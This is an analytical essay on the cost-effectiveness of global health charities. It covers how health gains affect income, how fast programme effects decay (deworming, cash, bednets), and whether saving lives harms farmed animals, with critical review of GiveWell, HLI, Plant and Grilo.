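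The estimated loss is larger than the production function can easily explain. If health did nothing for productivity and capital did not grow at all in 40 years, doubling the population would lower income per person by 24 to 34%, assuming workers earn 40 to 60% of income. The estimated loss is 41%, though it is imprecise enough to be consistent with these figures, and even with a loss of 8%. The size of the estimate also suggests that the least healthy countries may have had other disadvantages after 1940. Acemoglu and Johnson call the small response of total output a potential puzzle.

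### Were the unhealthy countries going to grow slowly anyway?

The countries with the worst health in 1940 had the most to gain from penicillin and DDT. Bloom, Canning and Fink (2014) object in *Disease and Development Revisited* that Acemoglu and Johnson left initial health out of their model. A child who was often ill in 1940 may have been a less productive worker in 1965, even if new drugs had arrived by then. If so, Acemoglu and Johnson mistook the effects of earlier illness for effects of better health.

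The two explanations are very hard to separate. In a 2013 draft, Bloom and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between a country's life expectancy in 1940 and the growth in its life expectancy over the next 60 years. Once they include life expectancy in 1940, predicted mortality has almost no power to explain which countries' health improved, so it is useless as an instrument. A simpler regression without the instrument then shows a positive link between health gains and income, but they acknowledge that this does not establish cause. In a 2009 draft, they had concluded more confidently that better health appeared to have raised incomes.

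Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) replied the same year, in a paper also called *Disease and Development*, with three tests:

- They controlled for life expectancy in 1900, which overlaps less with predicted mortality than the 1940 figure does. For 1940 to 1980, the effect of 1% more life expectancy on income per person shrank from −1.31% to −0.10%, with a standard error of 0.42. For 1940 to 2000 it was −0.93%.
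- They estimated their critics' own equation by another method and got −1.26% and −1.55%, close to their original results.
- They took an estimate, built up from studies of individuals, that raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 years increases income per person by 15% in the long run, or 25% at most. Even if initial health had an effect of that size on later growth, the remaining effect of health gains was not positive.

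They reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of a benefit, but the first test also removes most of the evidence of harm over 40 years.

Hansen and Lønstrup (2013), in *The Rise of Life Expectancy and Economic Growth in the 20th Century*, added data from 1900 for 35 countries to compare each country's growth before and after the breakthroughs. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in life expectancy lowered growth in income per person by about 20 points over 40 years. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson, although it relies on an assumption about initial life expectancy that Hansen and Lønstrup call questionable. They also describe work by Cervellati and Sunde, who found a positive effect in countries where birth rates had already begun to fall, and a negative but statistically insignificant effect elsewhere. The production function predicts such a difference, because saving lives adds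 fewer people where parents respond by having fewer children.

Researchers still disagree. The literature review in *The burden of disease and economic growth* (2024) lists positive, negative, inconclusive and non-linear results. The effect on population is better supported than the effect on income per person, and Hansen and Lønstrup also find it. The data from the 1940s are strong evidence against the most optimistic claims, such as an earlier estimate that eliminating malaria could add up to 2.6% a year to Africa's growth per person. But they do not rule out a 15% gain in income per person over several decades, or a substantial loss.

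### Malaria in childhood and income in adulthood

The evidence that healthier children earn more as adults is better, though it is also historical. Hoyt Bleakley (2010) studied a campaign against malaria in the southern United States in the 1920s and three campaigns in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in the 1950s. He compared people born before and after each campaign, in areas where malaria had been common and areas where it had been rare. In the United States, growing up after the campaign raised the adult incomes of white men from the most malarial areas by about 16% relative to those from the least malarial areas.

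Cutler and colleagues (2010) made a similar comparison for India's anti-malaria campaign in the 1950s. Where malaria had fallen by 10 percentage points, men's households later spent 1.5% to 6.8% more, depending on the statistical method. The researchers found almost no effect for women and no improvement in schooling.

GiveWell converts both results into a gain per case of malaria. It divides Bleakley's 16% by 15 years of childhood, which gives 1.1% a year, and assumes that the campaign prevented about 48 cases a year for every 100 children. That comes to 2.2% per case. The same steps give 2% for India, and the weighted average is 2.15%. GiveWell then discounts it:

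2.15% × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.6%.

The first two factors, 0.40 and 0.75, multiply to 0.30, which GiveWell calls its 70% discount. GiveWell uses 0.75 because it assumes that women, who are half the population, gain half as much as men. It uses 0.90 because nets remove fewer lingering infections than eradication did. The 0.40 is a judgement about how far to trust old, non-randomized studies in a field where journals may prefer positive results. For comparison, GiveWell keeps 95% of the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine, 74% for vitamin A and 13% for deworming.

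Reviewers disagree about the two studies. David Roodman reanalysed Bleakley's data in GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas* and mostly supported the findings, with more confidence in the three Latin American countries than in the United States. A later review that GiveWell commissioned, Rethink Priorities' *The long term effects of childhood malaria*, is sceptical of the effect sizes in both studies, partly because the historical data on malaria are so imprecise. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* criticises GiveWell for giving little justification for an effect that made up 34% of the benefits of nets. GiveWell's December 2023 report gives a much longer justification, but the 0.40 is still a guess.

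GiveWell also checks the 0.6% against economic growth in Africa. Malaria has fallen by about 25 cases a year per 100 people since 2000. If the 0.6% is right, that would raise the incomes of people protected throughout childhood by about 2.25%, and average income by perhaps 1%. Average income has roughly doubled in that time, so the estimate isn't absurdly high, but an effect of zero would also pass this check.

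### Do the gains come at other people's expense?

Bleakley and Cutler measured differences between people who escaped malaria and people who benefited less from the campaigns. These differences can overstate the total gain. If one man earns $50 more because he takes a customer from another man, who earns $50 less, the difference between their earnings grows by $100, but the country's total income doesn't change.

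In the production function, healthier workers lower other workers' pay because they add labour to the same land and capital. But the owners of land and capital gain about as much as other workers lose, so the country's total gain roughly equals the healthier workers' extra pay. Many poor families farm their own land, so they share in both the loss and the gain.

If healthier people compete for a fixed number of good jobs, such as government posts, or for something nobody owns, such as fish in a lake, the country's total gain is smaller than their extra pay. Neither part of the 70% discount accounts for this loss. If a third of the later income from nets in Uganda came at other people's expense, the estimate of 15.5 times cash would fall to about 13.8. If all of it did, the estimate would be 10.5. But people who earn more also spend more, and in Kenya the extra spending from cash transfers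 helped the recipients' neighbours.

### Do nets raise productivity more than population?

Acemoglu and Johnson's result may be a poor guide to the effects of bednets, because it mostly reflects other diseases. Between 1940 and 1960, annual deaths from tuberculosis and from pneumonia each fell by an average of about 150 per 100,000 people in the countries they studied, while deaths from malaria fell by just under 20. Malaria makes many more people ill than it kills, so controlling it could raise productivity a lot for each person added to the population.

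GiveWell's figures for Uganda allow a rough test. Each $1 million spent on nets prevents about 80,000 childhood malaria cases. A 0.6% gain for each case is equivalent to 480 extra workers. The nets also avert 294 deaths of young children and 70 at older ages, which adds at most about 270 people after subtracting the births that no longer happen, using the ratios in the previous section. Once they are all of working age, the economy has the equivalent of 750 more workers but only 270 more people to support.

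If workers earn 60% of income and capital and land stay fixed, output rises by 0.6 × 750, or 450 average incomes. Keeping income per person from falling takes 270, so income per person rises slightly. If workers earn 40%, output rises by 300 average incomes, which is still just enough. If capital also grew, income per person would rise more.

This conclusion depends on GiveWell's uncertain estimate of later income. At the low end of the range, 0.3% per case, income per person would still rise if workers earn 60% of income but fall if they earn 40%. A lasting increase in births from healthier mothers would also count against nets.

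Average income can fall without anyone becoming poorer, as when a child who would have died survives and grows up to earn less than the average. But the child's siblings do lose if they have to divide the family farm among more heirs. A donor who cares about the people affected should therefore count losses like these, but not the fall in the average that comes only from adding a below-average earner.

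### Do more people mean more ideas?

The production function used so far leaves out technology. In the long run, more people also produce more inventions and discoveries, and an idea, unlike a field, doesn't have to be divided among its users. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) compares this benefit with the loss from dividing natural resources among more people.

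In their model, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and some old ideas fall out of use. A larger population can keep a larger stock of ideas in use. Let i be the percentage by which 1% more people eventually raises productivity, e the share of income that goes to natural resources, and b the share that goes to capital. Then 1% more people changes long-run income per person by

(i − e)/(1 − b) per cent.

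Natural resources account for less than 5% of world income, and that share has not trended upward in half a century, even though the population doubled. Eden and Kuruc estimate in a 2023 draft that the share would have to be about ten times as large to reverse their result. If e is 0.05, i is 0.5 (ten times e) and b is 0.3, then 1% more people raises income per person by about 0.64%.

This result comes from comparing world populations that have settled at different sizes, so it is weak evidence about Uganda over the next 40 years. Ideas from elsewhere reach Uganda whether or not its own population grows, but population growth means more people depend on its farmland. Eden and Kuruc point out that natural resources matter more in developing countries, and that population growth there may leave parents with less to invest in each child.

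Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*, estimate how much income each country loses when more people share its natural resources. They find that projected population growth this century lowers income more than an extreme climate scenario does, and that both do the most damage in similar places. Their method measures only the effect of fixed natural resources, so the estimate doesn't rule out a worldwide benefit from the extra ideas a larger population produces.

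Even that benefit may matter less than it seems. *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (2024), by Eden's co-author Kuruc, argues that a larger population makes both ideas and people arrive sooner. If living standards depend on how many people have already lived and contributed ideas, the ten-billionth person born from now inherits about the same knowledge whether that birth comes in 80 years or 120. A larger population then raises income per person at any date, but each successive life may be no better than it would have been with a smaller population.

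## How long do the effects of a programme last?

GiveWell assumes in its model of nets that a child who avoids malaria earns more for 40 years as an adult. Nobody has followed the children in a modern net campaign for that long. Few randomised studies track people for even a decade, and GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) puts the number for aid programmes at about 20. Evaluators therefore have to guess how fast most effects fade, and this guess can influence the final estimate more than the effect they measured.

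### The decay formula

Let G be the value of a programme's effect in its first year. Let d be the decay rate, the share of the effect that disappears each year, and q the discount rate, the percentage by which an evaluator marks down benefits for each year of waiting. If the effect fades steadily and never stops completely, its total value is

G/(1 + q) + G(1 − d)/(1 + q)² + … = G/(d + q).

The table uses GiveWell's discount rate of 4%.

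| Decay rate | Total value | Effect left after 2 years | Effect left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25G | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 11G | 90% | 60% |
| 12% | 6G | 77% | 28% |
| 20% | 4G | 64% | 11% |

A programme whose effect never fades is worth six times as much as one that starts equally well and loses 20% of its effect a year. Few trials are precise enough to detect the difference early on. If a programme raises incomes by 10% at first, the gain after two years is 9% if it fades by 5% a year and 6.4% if it fades by 20%. In the Kenyan deworming trial described below, one of the longest ever run, the estimated effect on earnings has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, more than twice the gap between those two gains.

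If the income gain from nets decayed by 5% a year, the 13.4 years of gain in GiveWell's model would fall to 7.3, and the estimate for Uganda would fall from 15.5 to about 13.2 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

### Deworming in Kenya

In 1998 a charity began treating children for intestinal worms at primary schools in Busia, in western Kenya, where more than 90% of pupils were infected. It could not afford to start everywhere at once, so the organisers listed the 75 schools and split them into three groups by assigning every third school on the list to the same group. The groups started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Pupils in the first two groups got about 2.4 more years of treatment than those in the last. Researchers have followed about 7,500 of the pupils ever since, and after 20 years they interviewed 84% of those still alive.

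*Worms at Work* (Baird, Hicks and colleagues, 2015) found that after ten years, women from the treated schools were about a quarter more likely to have attended secondary school. Among people with paid jobs, those from the treated schools earned 20% more. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) added surveys at 15 and 20 years. Across those two rounds, the treated group consumed 14% more (p = 0.06), and in the 20-year round alone, 10% more. The gains were concentrated among men and among people who had been over 12 when the programme began. Those who had been younger consumed 8% less than their comparison group, though that could be chance.

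Whether the effect on earnings faded depends on how one measures it. The dollar gains below come from Hamory and colleagues, and the comparison group's earnings come from *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, a 2023 analysis by GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen.

| Years after treatment | Extra earnings per year | Comparison group's earnings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $87 | $330 | 26% |
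| 15 | $83 | $1,165 | 7% |
| 20 | $85 | $2,133 | 4% |

The gain hardly changed in dollars but fell sharply as a percentage, which is what GiveWell's unit of value depends on. The percentage fell because everyone else's earnings rose, but part of that rise is an artefact of the ten-year survey, which left out farm profits and took place while many people were still in school. None of the three gains is statistically distinguishable from zero.

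### The dispute over decay

GiveWell used to treat the surveys as three noisy measurements of one constant effect. It averaged the earnings and consumption results to get a gain of about 11%, cut this by 87% because it found such a large effect implausible, and assumed that the remaining 1.4% lasted for 40 years. In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* objected that the same data imply a decay rate of about 12% a year. Including this decay would have reduced the total benefit by 60% and put nearly all of GiveWell's deworming charities below its bar at the time, which was 10 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers. Using only the earnings data from the last two rounds, which GiveWell trusted more, would still have halved the benefit.

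In its defence, GiveWell told HLI that it had a strong prior belief that deworming helps children learn and so raises their pay for life, and that it thought the 87% discount was already severe enough. HLI replied that these surveys were the only long-run data on the question, and that a discount for one doubt shouldn't be used to cover a different one without saying so. HLI argued that if GiveWell found a mistake in one input, it should correct that input and not adjust another to keep the answer plausible.

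Cohen conceded that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight. The revised model gives equal weight to the old interpretation and to a real decline. To model a real decline, Cohen shrank each survey's result separately towards a prior of a constant 1% gain, which produced gains of 1.6% at 10 years, 1.5% at 15 and 1.3% at 20. These gains decay by only about 2% a year, which lowers the present value of the benefit by 19%, from 0.115 to 0.093. Because a real decline gets half the weight, the final adjustment is −10%.

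The adjustment is small because GiveWell gives its prior much more weight than the Kenyan data. In that prior, GiveWell assumes that the effect is tiny and stays constant. An evaluator who expected the effects of childhood programmes to fade would make a much larger cut based on the same surveys. Cohen supported the assumption of constancy with a quick review of ten other long-run studies of childhood conditions and programmes. Three suggested that effects shrink over time, two suggested that they grow, and five were mixed. The review is a reasonable basis for uncertainty about the trend, but it only weakly supports assuming that there is none.

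HLI accepted that GiveWell's model should start from a higher initial effect, and reduced its estimate of the correction from 60–70% to 10–30%. It had also pointed out that GiveWell's model uses the same lifelong duration for the income gains from nets. HLI estimated, with low confidence, that correcting this would lower the value of nets by 3–10%.

Location has mattered more for actual grants. Before the adjustment, GiveWell estimated deworming at 38 times cash in Kenya and −1 times cash on the island of Unguja in Zanzibar. Worms have since become much less common in Kenya, and GiveWell is ending its support there while continuing to pay for deworming in Nigeria.

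### Effects that reappear in the next generation

Assuming that effects decay at a steady rate can miss benefits that appear late. Walker, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, report that the children of people in the treated Kenyan schools were 22% less likely to die before age five, or 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. If each former pupil has three children, that is about one death averted for every 20 pupils. At less than $1 per pupil per year, the pills would have averted each death for under $50, compared with thousands of dollars for bed nets. A result this large needs to be confirmed elsewhere before anyone uses it at face value in a model.

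There is similar evidence for schooling. *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education* (Duflo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 years of follow-up from a randomised trial of secondary school scholarships in Ghana. Recipients had children later, and those children were half as likely to die in their first year. By age five, the children of women who had received scholarships scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests. An evaluator who tracked only the recipients' earnings would have missed these effects.

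### Cash transfers

GiveWell assumes that people who receive $1,000 from GiveDirectly consume 57% of it in the first year and save or invest the rest. In the second year they consume 40% of what they saved, and after that the gain shrinks by 20% a year until the tenth year, when the model stops. In Kenya this means $278 of extra consumption per person in the first year, $84 in the second, $67 in the third and $14 in the tenth. The gain in each later year is small, but in Rwanda the nine later years together add up to 134% of the value of the first, so more than half of recipients' modelled benefit depends on the assumed rate of decline.

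Several trials support a decline:

- In Malawi, researchers who recorded spending month by month found large early gains that fizzled out within two years.
- In the first Kenyan trial of GiveDirectly's programme, recipients spent 22% more than the comparison group after nine months and 9% more after three years. The later difference could be due to chance.
- In Uganda, young people who received about $400 each were ahead after two and four years, but not after nine.
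- In Ethiopia, unemployed young people who received $300 earned more after one year, and by the fifth year others had almost caught up.

The Ugandan gains later returned. During the Covid lockdowns, 12 years after the grants, men who had received one earned 22% more than men who had not, according to GiveDirectly. GiveWell notes that the researchers found no effects for women. The men's skills or tools may have protected them in a crisis even after their advantage in normal times had disappeared. A constant decay rate would not capture an effect that fades and then returns.

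The main evidence against fading comes from the large Kenyan experiment that found gains among recipients' neighbours. According to preliminary results, recipients were still spending 12% more than distant households after five to seven years, compared with 13% more in the first survey. GiveWell's model for Kenya predicts only 4 to 6% by then. If the gains did not fade after the second year, GiveWell's estimate for Rwanda would rise from 3.3 to 4.8 times its old value. GiveWell gives the result little weight because it has not been peer reviewed and conflicts with the other trials. That is defensible, but the Ugandan and Ethiopian grants were much smaller and went to young people looking for work, so they are an imperfect guide to what happens when whole villages receive cash.

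The household results were still unpublished in June 2026, but a short research note on local businesses is public. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) reports that after five to seven years, non-farm businesses in areas that had received more cash had 25% higher revenue and 18% higher profits, though neither figure is statistically significant. The clearest finding is that these areas had 23% more people, apparently because people had moved in. Some of the lasting growth may therefore be activity that would otherwise have taken place elsewhere.

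The next follow-up should help. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley*, a page on a grant for it, puts the total cost at $1.7 million. In 2022 GiveWell thought there was a 30% chance that the results would raise its estimate for cash by a fifth or more. With the full sample, the researchers expect to be able to detect a consumption gain of 7% or larger. GiveWell's model predicts a gain of 3% by the eighth year, so if the model is right, the study probably won't be able to distinguish the gain from zero. GiveDirectly expects ten-year results by mid-2027.

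### Saving the same child twice

The effect of averting a death can also be short-lived. Nets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A supplements reach the same children repeatedly, but GiveWell's models assume that each round saves different children. If a frail child needs the medicine to survive this year and needs it again to survive next year, the models count two deaths averted, although only one child was saved. GiveWell calls this repetitive saving.

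GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) gives the example of a million children who receive malaria medicine for five years. The medicine halves a 0.5% yearly risk of death, so it appears to save 2,500 children a year, or 12,500 in all. If the same 2,500 children are saved every year, the true total is 80% lower.

GiveWell's best guess is that the total is only about 10% too high, for two reasons. Malaria kills mostly the very young. The risk is about 1.1% in the first year of life and 0.1% in the fifth, so half of the benefit comes from the first year, before any child can be saved twice. The children in danger also change from year to year as outbreaks move and clinics run out of drugs. GiveWell assumes that 20% of those saved in any later year had been saved before:

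| Assumption | Children saved in five years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk each year, no overlap | 12,500 | |
| Equal risk each year, complete overlap | 2,500 | −80% |
| Falling risk, complete overlap | 5,654 | −55% |
| Falling risk, 20% overlap | 11,131 | −11% |

GiveWell's 20% overlap is the weak point in the estimate, because nobody can identify the children a preventive medicine saved. The closest available comparison is with children discharged from hospital after a severe illness. In one Kenyan study, 9.3% of young children treated for severe anaemia died within a year, about 27 times the usual rate. If the 5,654 children saved in the first year died at that rate in the second, they would account for about 530, or 7%, of the 7,400 malaria deaths expected that year without the medicine. The 20% therefore allows for children considerably frailer than those in the study. At an overlap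 of 40%, which GiveWell considers plausible, the correction would be 22%.

A programme might also do less good than it seems if the children it saves die soon after turning five. GiveWell found six studies that followed children for more than six years after they had slept under nets, including one that followed them for 22 years. The survival benefit lasted in all six, but none was randomised. GiveWell is also reluctant to value saving a child less because the child has a shorter life expectancy, since the same reasoning would make saving a life in Sweden worth more than saving one in Burkina Faso.

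### Forty-year forecasts and AI

No charity evaluator appears to have publicly shortened its time horizons because of AI. GiveWell based its decay adjustment for deworming on the Kenyan surveys and other studies of childhood. Yet in its model, a child who takes deworming pills in 2026 receives the benefits between about 2034 and 2074. The forecast assumes that better health or schooling will raise earnings roughly as much then as it does now.

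A simple allowance for this is to add to the formula a yearly chance, h, that economic change wipes out the gain:

total ≈ G/(d + q + h).

An h of 5% has the same effect as a decay rate of 5%, except that the risk also builds up before the benefit begins. At that rate, the income gains from nets would be worth about 4 years of gain instead of 13.4, and the Uganda estimate would fall from 15.5 to about 12 times cash, with the value of the lives saved unchanged. Most of the gain from a cash transfer comes within a few years, so it would barely change. But rapid growth could also make a healthy childhood more valuable, so the correction could go in either direction.

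### Effects that last for centuries

Some economic historians report effects that have lasted far longer than 40 years. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) studies a system of forced labour that Spain imposed on part of the Andes from 1573 to 1812. Households just inside its old boundary now consume about 25% less than those just outside. If the gap had been closing by 1% a year since 1812, incomes inside the boundary would have started nearly 90% lower than those outside, which is hard to believe. If the result is right, something must have kept renewing the disadvantage, and Dell points to land ownership and roads.

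Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that many findings of this kind could be noise. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, soil, religion and income, so they are not independent observations. Suppose a study covers 400 districts that fall into 16 regions, and the districts within each region are practically identical. The study effectively has 16 observations, and the true standard error is five times (√(400/16)) the one given by a calculation that treats all 400 districts as independent. A result that looked overwhelming, at four standard errors from zero, is then less than one standard error away.

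Kelly tested this on 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained modern outcomes better than the historical variable did. High statistical significance is therefore poor evidence of persistence unless the researchers have dealt with spatial correlation. The past may still have lasting effects, and some findings are more exposed to this problem than others. Historians also choose events that seem likely to have had lasting effects, so we can learn little from two centuries of forced labour about how long the effects of a net campaign will last.

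### Do most effects wash out?

The washing-out hypothesis holds that the expected difference between the effects of two actions shrinks quickly enough over time that the near future matters most. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) discuss it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as an objection to the view that the far future should dominate our choices. The hypothesis concerns what we can predict, so Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road is consistent with it.

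The fading gains from cash fit the hypothesis, but evidence about typical effects can't establish it. Suppose a programme's benefit is worth G in the first year, and 99.9% of it decays by 5% a year while 0.1% lasts for a million years. Without discounting, the part that fades is worth about 20G in total and the part that lasts is worth 1,000G. The lasting part would then be almost all of the programme's value, though no trial could detect it. With a 4% discount rate it would be worth only 0.025G, so an evaluator who discounts all benefits at that rate has in effect assumed that lasting effects this small don't matter.

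Philosophers have proposed a few kinds of effect that might not fade over time. Human extinction is the clearest example, because nobody would be left to reverse it. A political system or set of values might also become so entrenched that it prevents its own replacement. Changes in population or economic growth can compound for a while, though limits on land, energy or ideas may eventually erase the difference. These effects count in a programme's favour only if a donor has some reason to think the programme makes the good outcome more likely. Greaves doubts that anyone can know this about bednets.

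## Does saving human lives harm animals more than it helps people?

A child saved by a bednet may eat chicken, eggs and fish for another sixty years. If farmers raise more animals to meet that demand, and the animals suffer, the harm counts against the net. This argument is known as the meat-eater problem, and it has four premises:

1. People eat more animal products in total when there are more of them, or when they are richer.
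2. Farmers respond by raising more animals.
3. Many of those animals have lives that are bad overall.
4. Their suffering may be greater than the benefit to people.

The first premise is the least disputed. The economist Jayson Lusk notes that development economists have long known that poor people buy more meat as they earn more. The last two premises are the most contested. If all four are true, a life-saving programme's effects on animals alone could bring its flow-through ratio below −1.

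The EA Forum's short encyclopaedia entry *Meat-eating problem* traces the argument to *The poor meat eater problem*, a 2009 post by Jesper Östman on the online forum Felicifia. Östman suggested that charities that make poor people healthier and richer may promote factory farming. For years the discussion stayed mostly on such forums.

### Plant's argument about rescue

*The Meat Eater Problem* (Plant, 2022) gave the argument its first rigorous treatment. Plant, a philosopher at Oxford and the Happier Lives Institute, addresses people who, like Peter Singer, hold two common beliefs. One is that we must save a stranger's life when we easily can, as in Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. The other is that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes.

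Plant starts from the principle that nobody has a duty to bring about the greater of two evils. If someone drowning in a pond is a dictator who will go on to torture thousands, we don't have to pull him out. An ordinary meat eater might be a similar case. In the United States, there are about five years of chicken life for every year of human life. Plant thinks an average hour of human life is only mildly pleasant, and that an average hour in a factory farm could easily be as unpleasant as that hour is pleasant. If so, a meat eater causes about five times as much unhappiness as the happiness they experience. Letting a stranger drown would then be the lesser evil, and there would be no duty to save them.

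Most of Plant's replies to objections ask whether the objection could close a fivefold gap:

- Human lives also contain friendship, knowledge and other goods. These would have to be worth four times as much as happiness.
- Animals may matter less than people. The discount would have to be at least 80%, and Plant knows of no living philosopher who defends one that large.
- Meat grown in laboratories may replace factory farming. For a 30-year-old with 40 years left to live, this would have to happen within eight years.
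- Harm that comes about through someone else's choices may count for less. A discount of 10% would rarely matter.
- Many small harms may never add up to a death, just as no number of headaches does. But a chicken raised for meat is awake for over 750 hours, so its suffering is hardly comparable to a headache.

The rescuer could also ask the stranger to give up meat, but Plant expects most strangers to ignore the request. Or the rescuer could donate to an animal charity to make up for the harm. But someone who cares only about consequences would do even better to donate and not rescue the stranger, and many other moral theories do not let people make up for harming some by helping others.

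Plant concludes that people who think factory farming causes terrible suffering could reasonably believe that letting strangers drown is the lesser evil, so the duty to rescue is less obvious than it seems. Plant does not claim to have shown that this belief is true. If it is, our duty is only to save people we are confident don't eat meat, and Singer would have to say that saving anyone else is wrong. It wouldn't follow that we should kill people, since campaigning against factory farms would do far more good. Plant calls the conclusion distasteful and thinks the case is much weaker in poor countries.

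Plant is too quick to dismiss the objection that nobody can compare a chicken's misery with a person's happiness. Plant answers that anyone who thinks eating meat is wrong has already made such a comparison. But that person only had to weigh the misery against the pleasure of eating meat, which is much easier than weighing it against the value of a person's life. Suppose eating meat adds 2% to the value of a year of someone's life. Five chicken-years outweigh that pleasure if each is more than 0.4% as bad as a human year is good. To outweigh the whole human year, each has to be more than 20% as bad, which is 50 times as much. A reader can therefore consistently be sure that the chickens' misery outweighs the pleasure of eating meat and still doubt that it outweighs the whole human year.

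However, someone who doubts that a chicken-year is very bad may still conclude that saving human lives does more harm than good. If they think there is a 90% chance that a chicken-year is 5% as bad as a human year is good, and a 10% chance that it is 200% as bad, its expected badness is 24.5% of the value of a human year, which is above Plant's threshold.

### Estimating the harm

The harm to animals from one extra year of human life is the sum, over all species, of

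n × t × s × u.

Here n is the number of animals a person eats in a year, and t is how many years each one lives. The supply response, s, is the number of extra animals farmers raise for each extra one that people want to buy, and u is how bad a year of the animal's life is compared with how good a year of human life is. If the result is above 1, the harm is greater than the benefit. The number of years a programme adds to someone's life multiplies the harm and the benefit equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison unless diets or farms change.

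For the United States, Plant uses figures from 2005. Farms raised about 9 billion chickens a year, or 30 per person, and the average bird lived for about 0.16 years, so 4.8 chickens were alive at any time for each American. Plant rounds this to five. Americans ate nearly 20% more chicken by weight in 2021 than in 2005.

Plant takes s to be 1. A shop may order chickens in batches of 50, so most purchases change nothing, but one in 50 triggers an order for 50 more, an average of one extra chicken per purchase. The true figure is probably below 1, because extra demand also raises prices, which leads other people to eat less meat. The table uses 0.7 as an illustration.

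The most detailed estimate for poorer countries is Vasco Grilo's *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*. Grilo assumes that it would take 2.27 years of nearly perfect happiness to make up for one year as a factory-farmed chicken, and that chickens feel things about a third as intensely as people do. These assumptions make u about 0.75. A reader commenting on Scott Weathers's 2016 forum post *The meat eater problem* said that Malawians eat a twenty-fifth as much meat as Americans, and the table uses that figure for Malawi.

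| Chickens and other poultry only | Malawi | Nigeria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds alive per person | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Harm if u = 1 and s = 1 (Plant) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Harm if u = 0.75 and s = 1 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 3.6 |
| Harm if u = 0.75 and s = 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| Value of u at which harm equals benefit, if s = 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

By these figures, an extra American does more harm than good under most assumptions that give significant weight to chickens' welfare, while an extra Malawian does so only if a year of a chicken's life is five times as bad as a year of human life is good.

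### Which inputs change the sign?

Counting fish and shrimp makes the result for Nigeria much worse. These are Grilo's figures for 2022, with harm measured in healthy years of human life.

| Nigeria, 2022 | Alive per person | Harm per animal-year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 1.12 | 0.754 | 0.84 |
| Farmed fish and similar animals | 1.08 | 0.165 | 0.18 |
| Farmed shrimp | 4.08 | 0.265 | 1.08 |
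| All | | | 2.10 |

Grilo counts a year of life in Nigeria as 0.908 healthy years, so the harm is 2.31 times the benefit. The same method gives 5.17 for India, 34.6 for China and 15.5 for the world. In an earlier post, *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, Grilo found that counting all farmed animals would lower the value of saving a life by only about 9% in the average country where GiveWell's top charities work. The two posts cover different countries and use different assumptions, but a gap this wide between one author's estimates shows how little the data constrain the answer.

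| Change to the estimate for Nigeria | Harm divided by benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 2.31 |
| Shrimp feel nothing | 1.12 |
| Shrimp feel slightly more intensely than people | 45.3 |
| Farmers raise 0.7 extra animals for each one demanded | 1.62 |
| Shrimp feel nothing, and the supply response is 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Poor families eat a third of the average poultry, half the fish and a tenth of the shrimp | 0.53 |

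The two alternative values for shrimp are the ends of a range from Rethink Priorities. Going from one end to the other by itself changes the result by a factor of 40, and surveys of what Nigerians eat could not narrow the range.

The last row matters most for evaluating bednets. Rural families often keep their own chickens or buy them from neighbours, and few can afford shrimp. Grilo agrees that the people these charities help probably harm fewer animals than the average Nigerian, but adds that poorer people are also less satisfied with their lives, so the benefit of saving them may also be smaller. That reply implies that saving a poor person is worth less than saving a rich one, which many donors would reject. Grilo also applies the figure for factory-farmed chickens to every bird in the country, including those in backyards.

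The consumption data may be wrong too. In a comment on *Meat consumption and production in developing countries*, a researcher at Stanford's Humane and Sustainable Food Lab wrote that their first response to an unusually low figure for Nigeria would be to suspect the data.

### What extra income does

Cash transfers and deworming affect animals mainly by making people richer. Kyle Bogosian (2015), in *Quantifying the Impact of Economic Growth on Meat Consumption*, started from a finding that people in African countries eat 1.66 kg more meat a year for every $1,000 of extra income per person. Bogosian divided this extra meat among species using data on low-income African countries, then applied the writer Brian Tomasik's estimates of the suffering involved in producing each kilogram.

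The middle estimates were 1 day of suffering a year for cattle and other large animals, 2 for pigs, goats and sheep, and 10 for chickens and rabbits. With a tenfold allowance for error in either direction, the ranges add up to roughly 1 to 190 days of animal suffering for each extra $1,000 of annual income.

This left out fish because Bogosian had misread the original study. Fish consumption rises by 0.79 kg per $1,000. The 2019 correction, *kbog did an oopsie*, put the total harm at 2 points on a scale from −100 to +100, or about 4% of the difference in welfare between living in India and living in Canada. Bogosian concluded that growth in general might be good or bad in the short run, but made an exception for lifting people out of serious poverty, where a little money adds a lot to welfare. Bogosian has since replaced the 2019 estimate with a larger model. These figures all rely on comparisons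 between countries, which may not show what happens when one family receives money.

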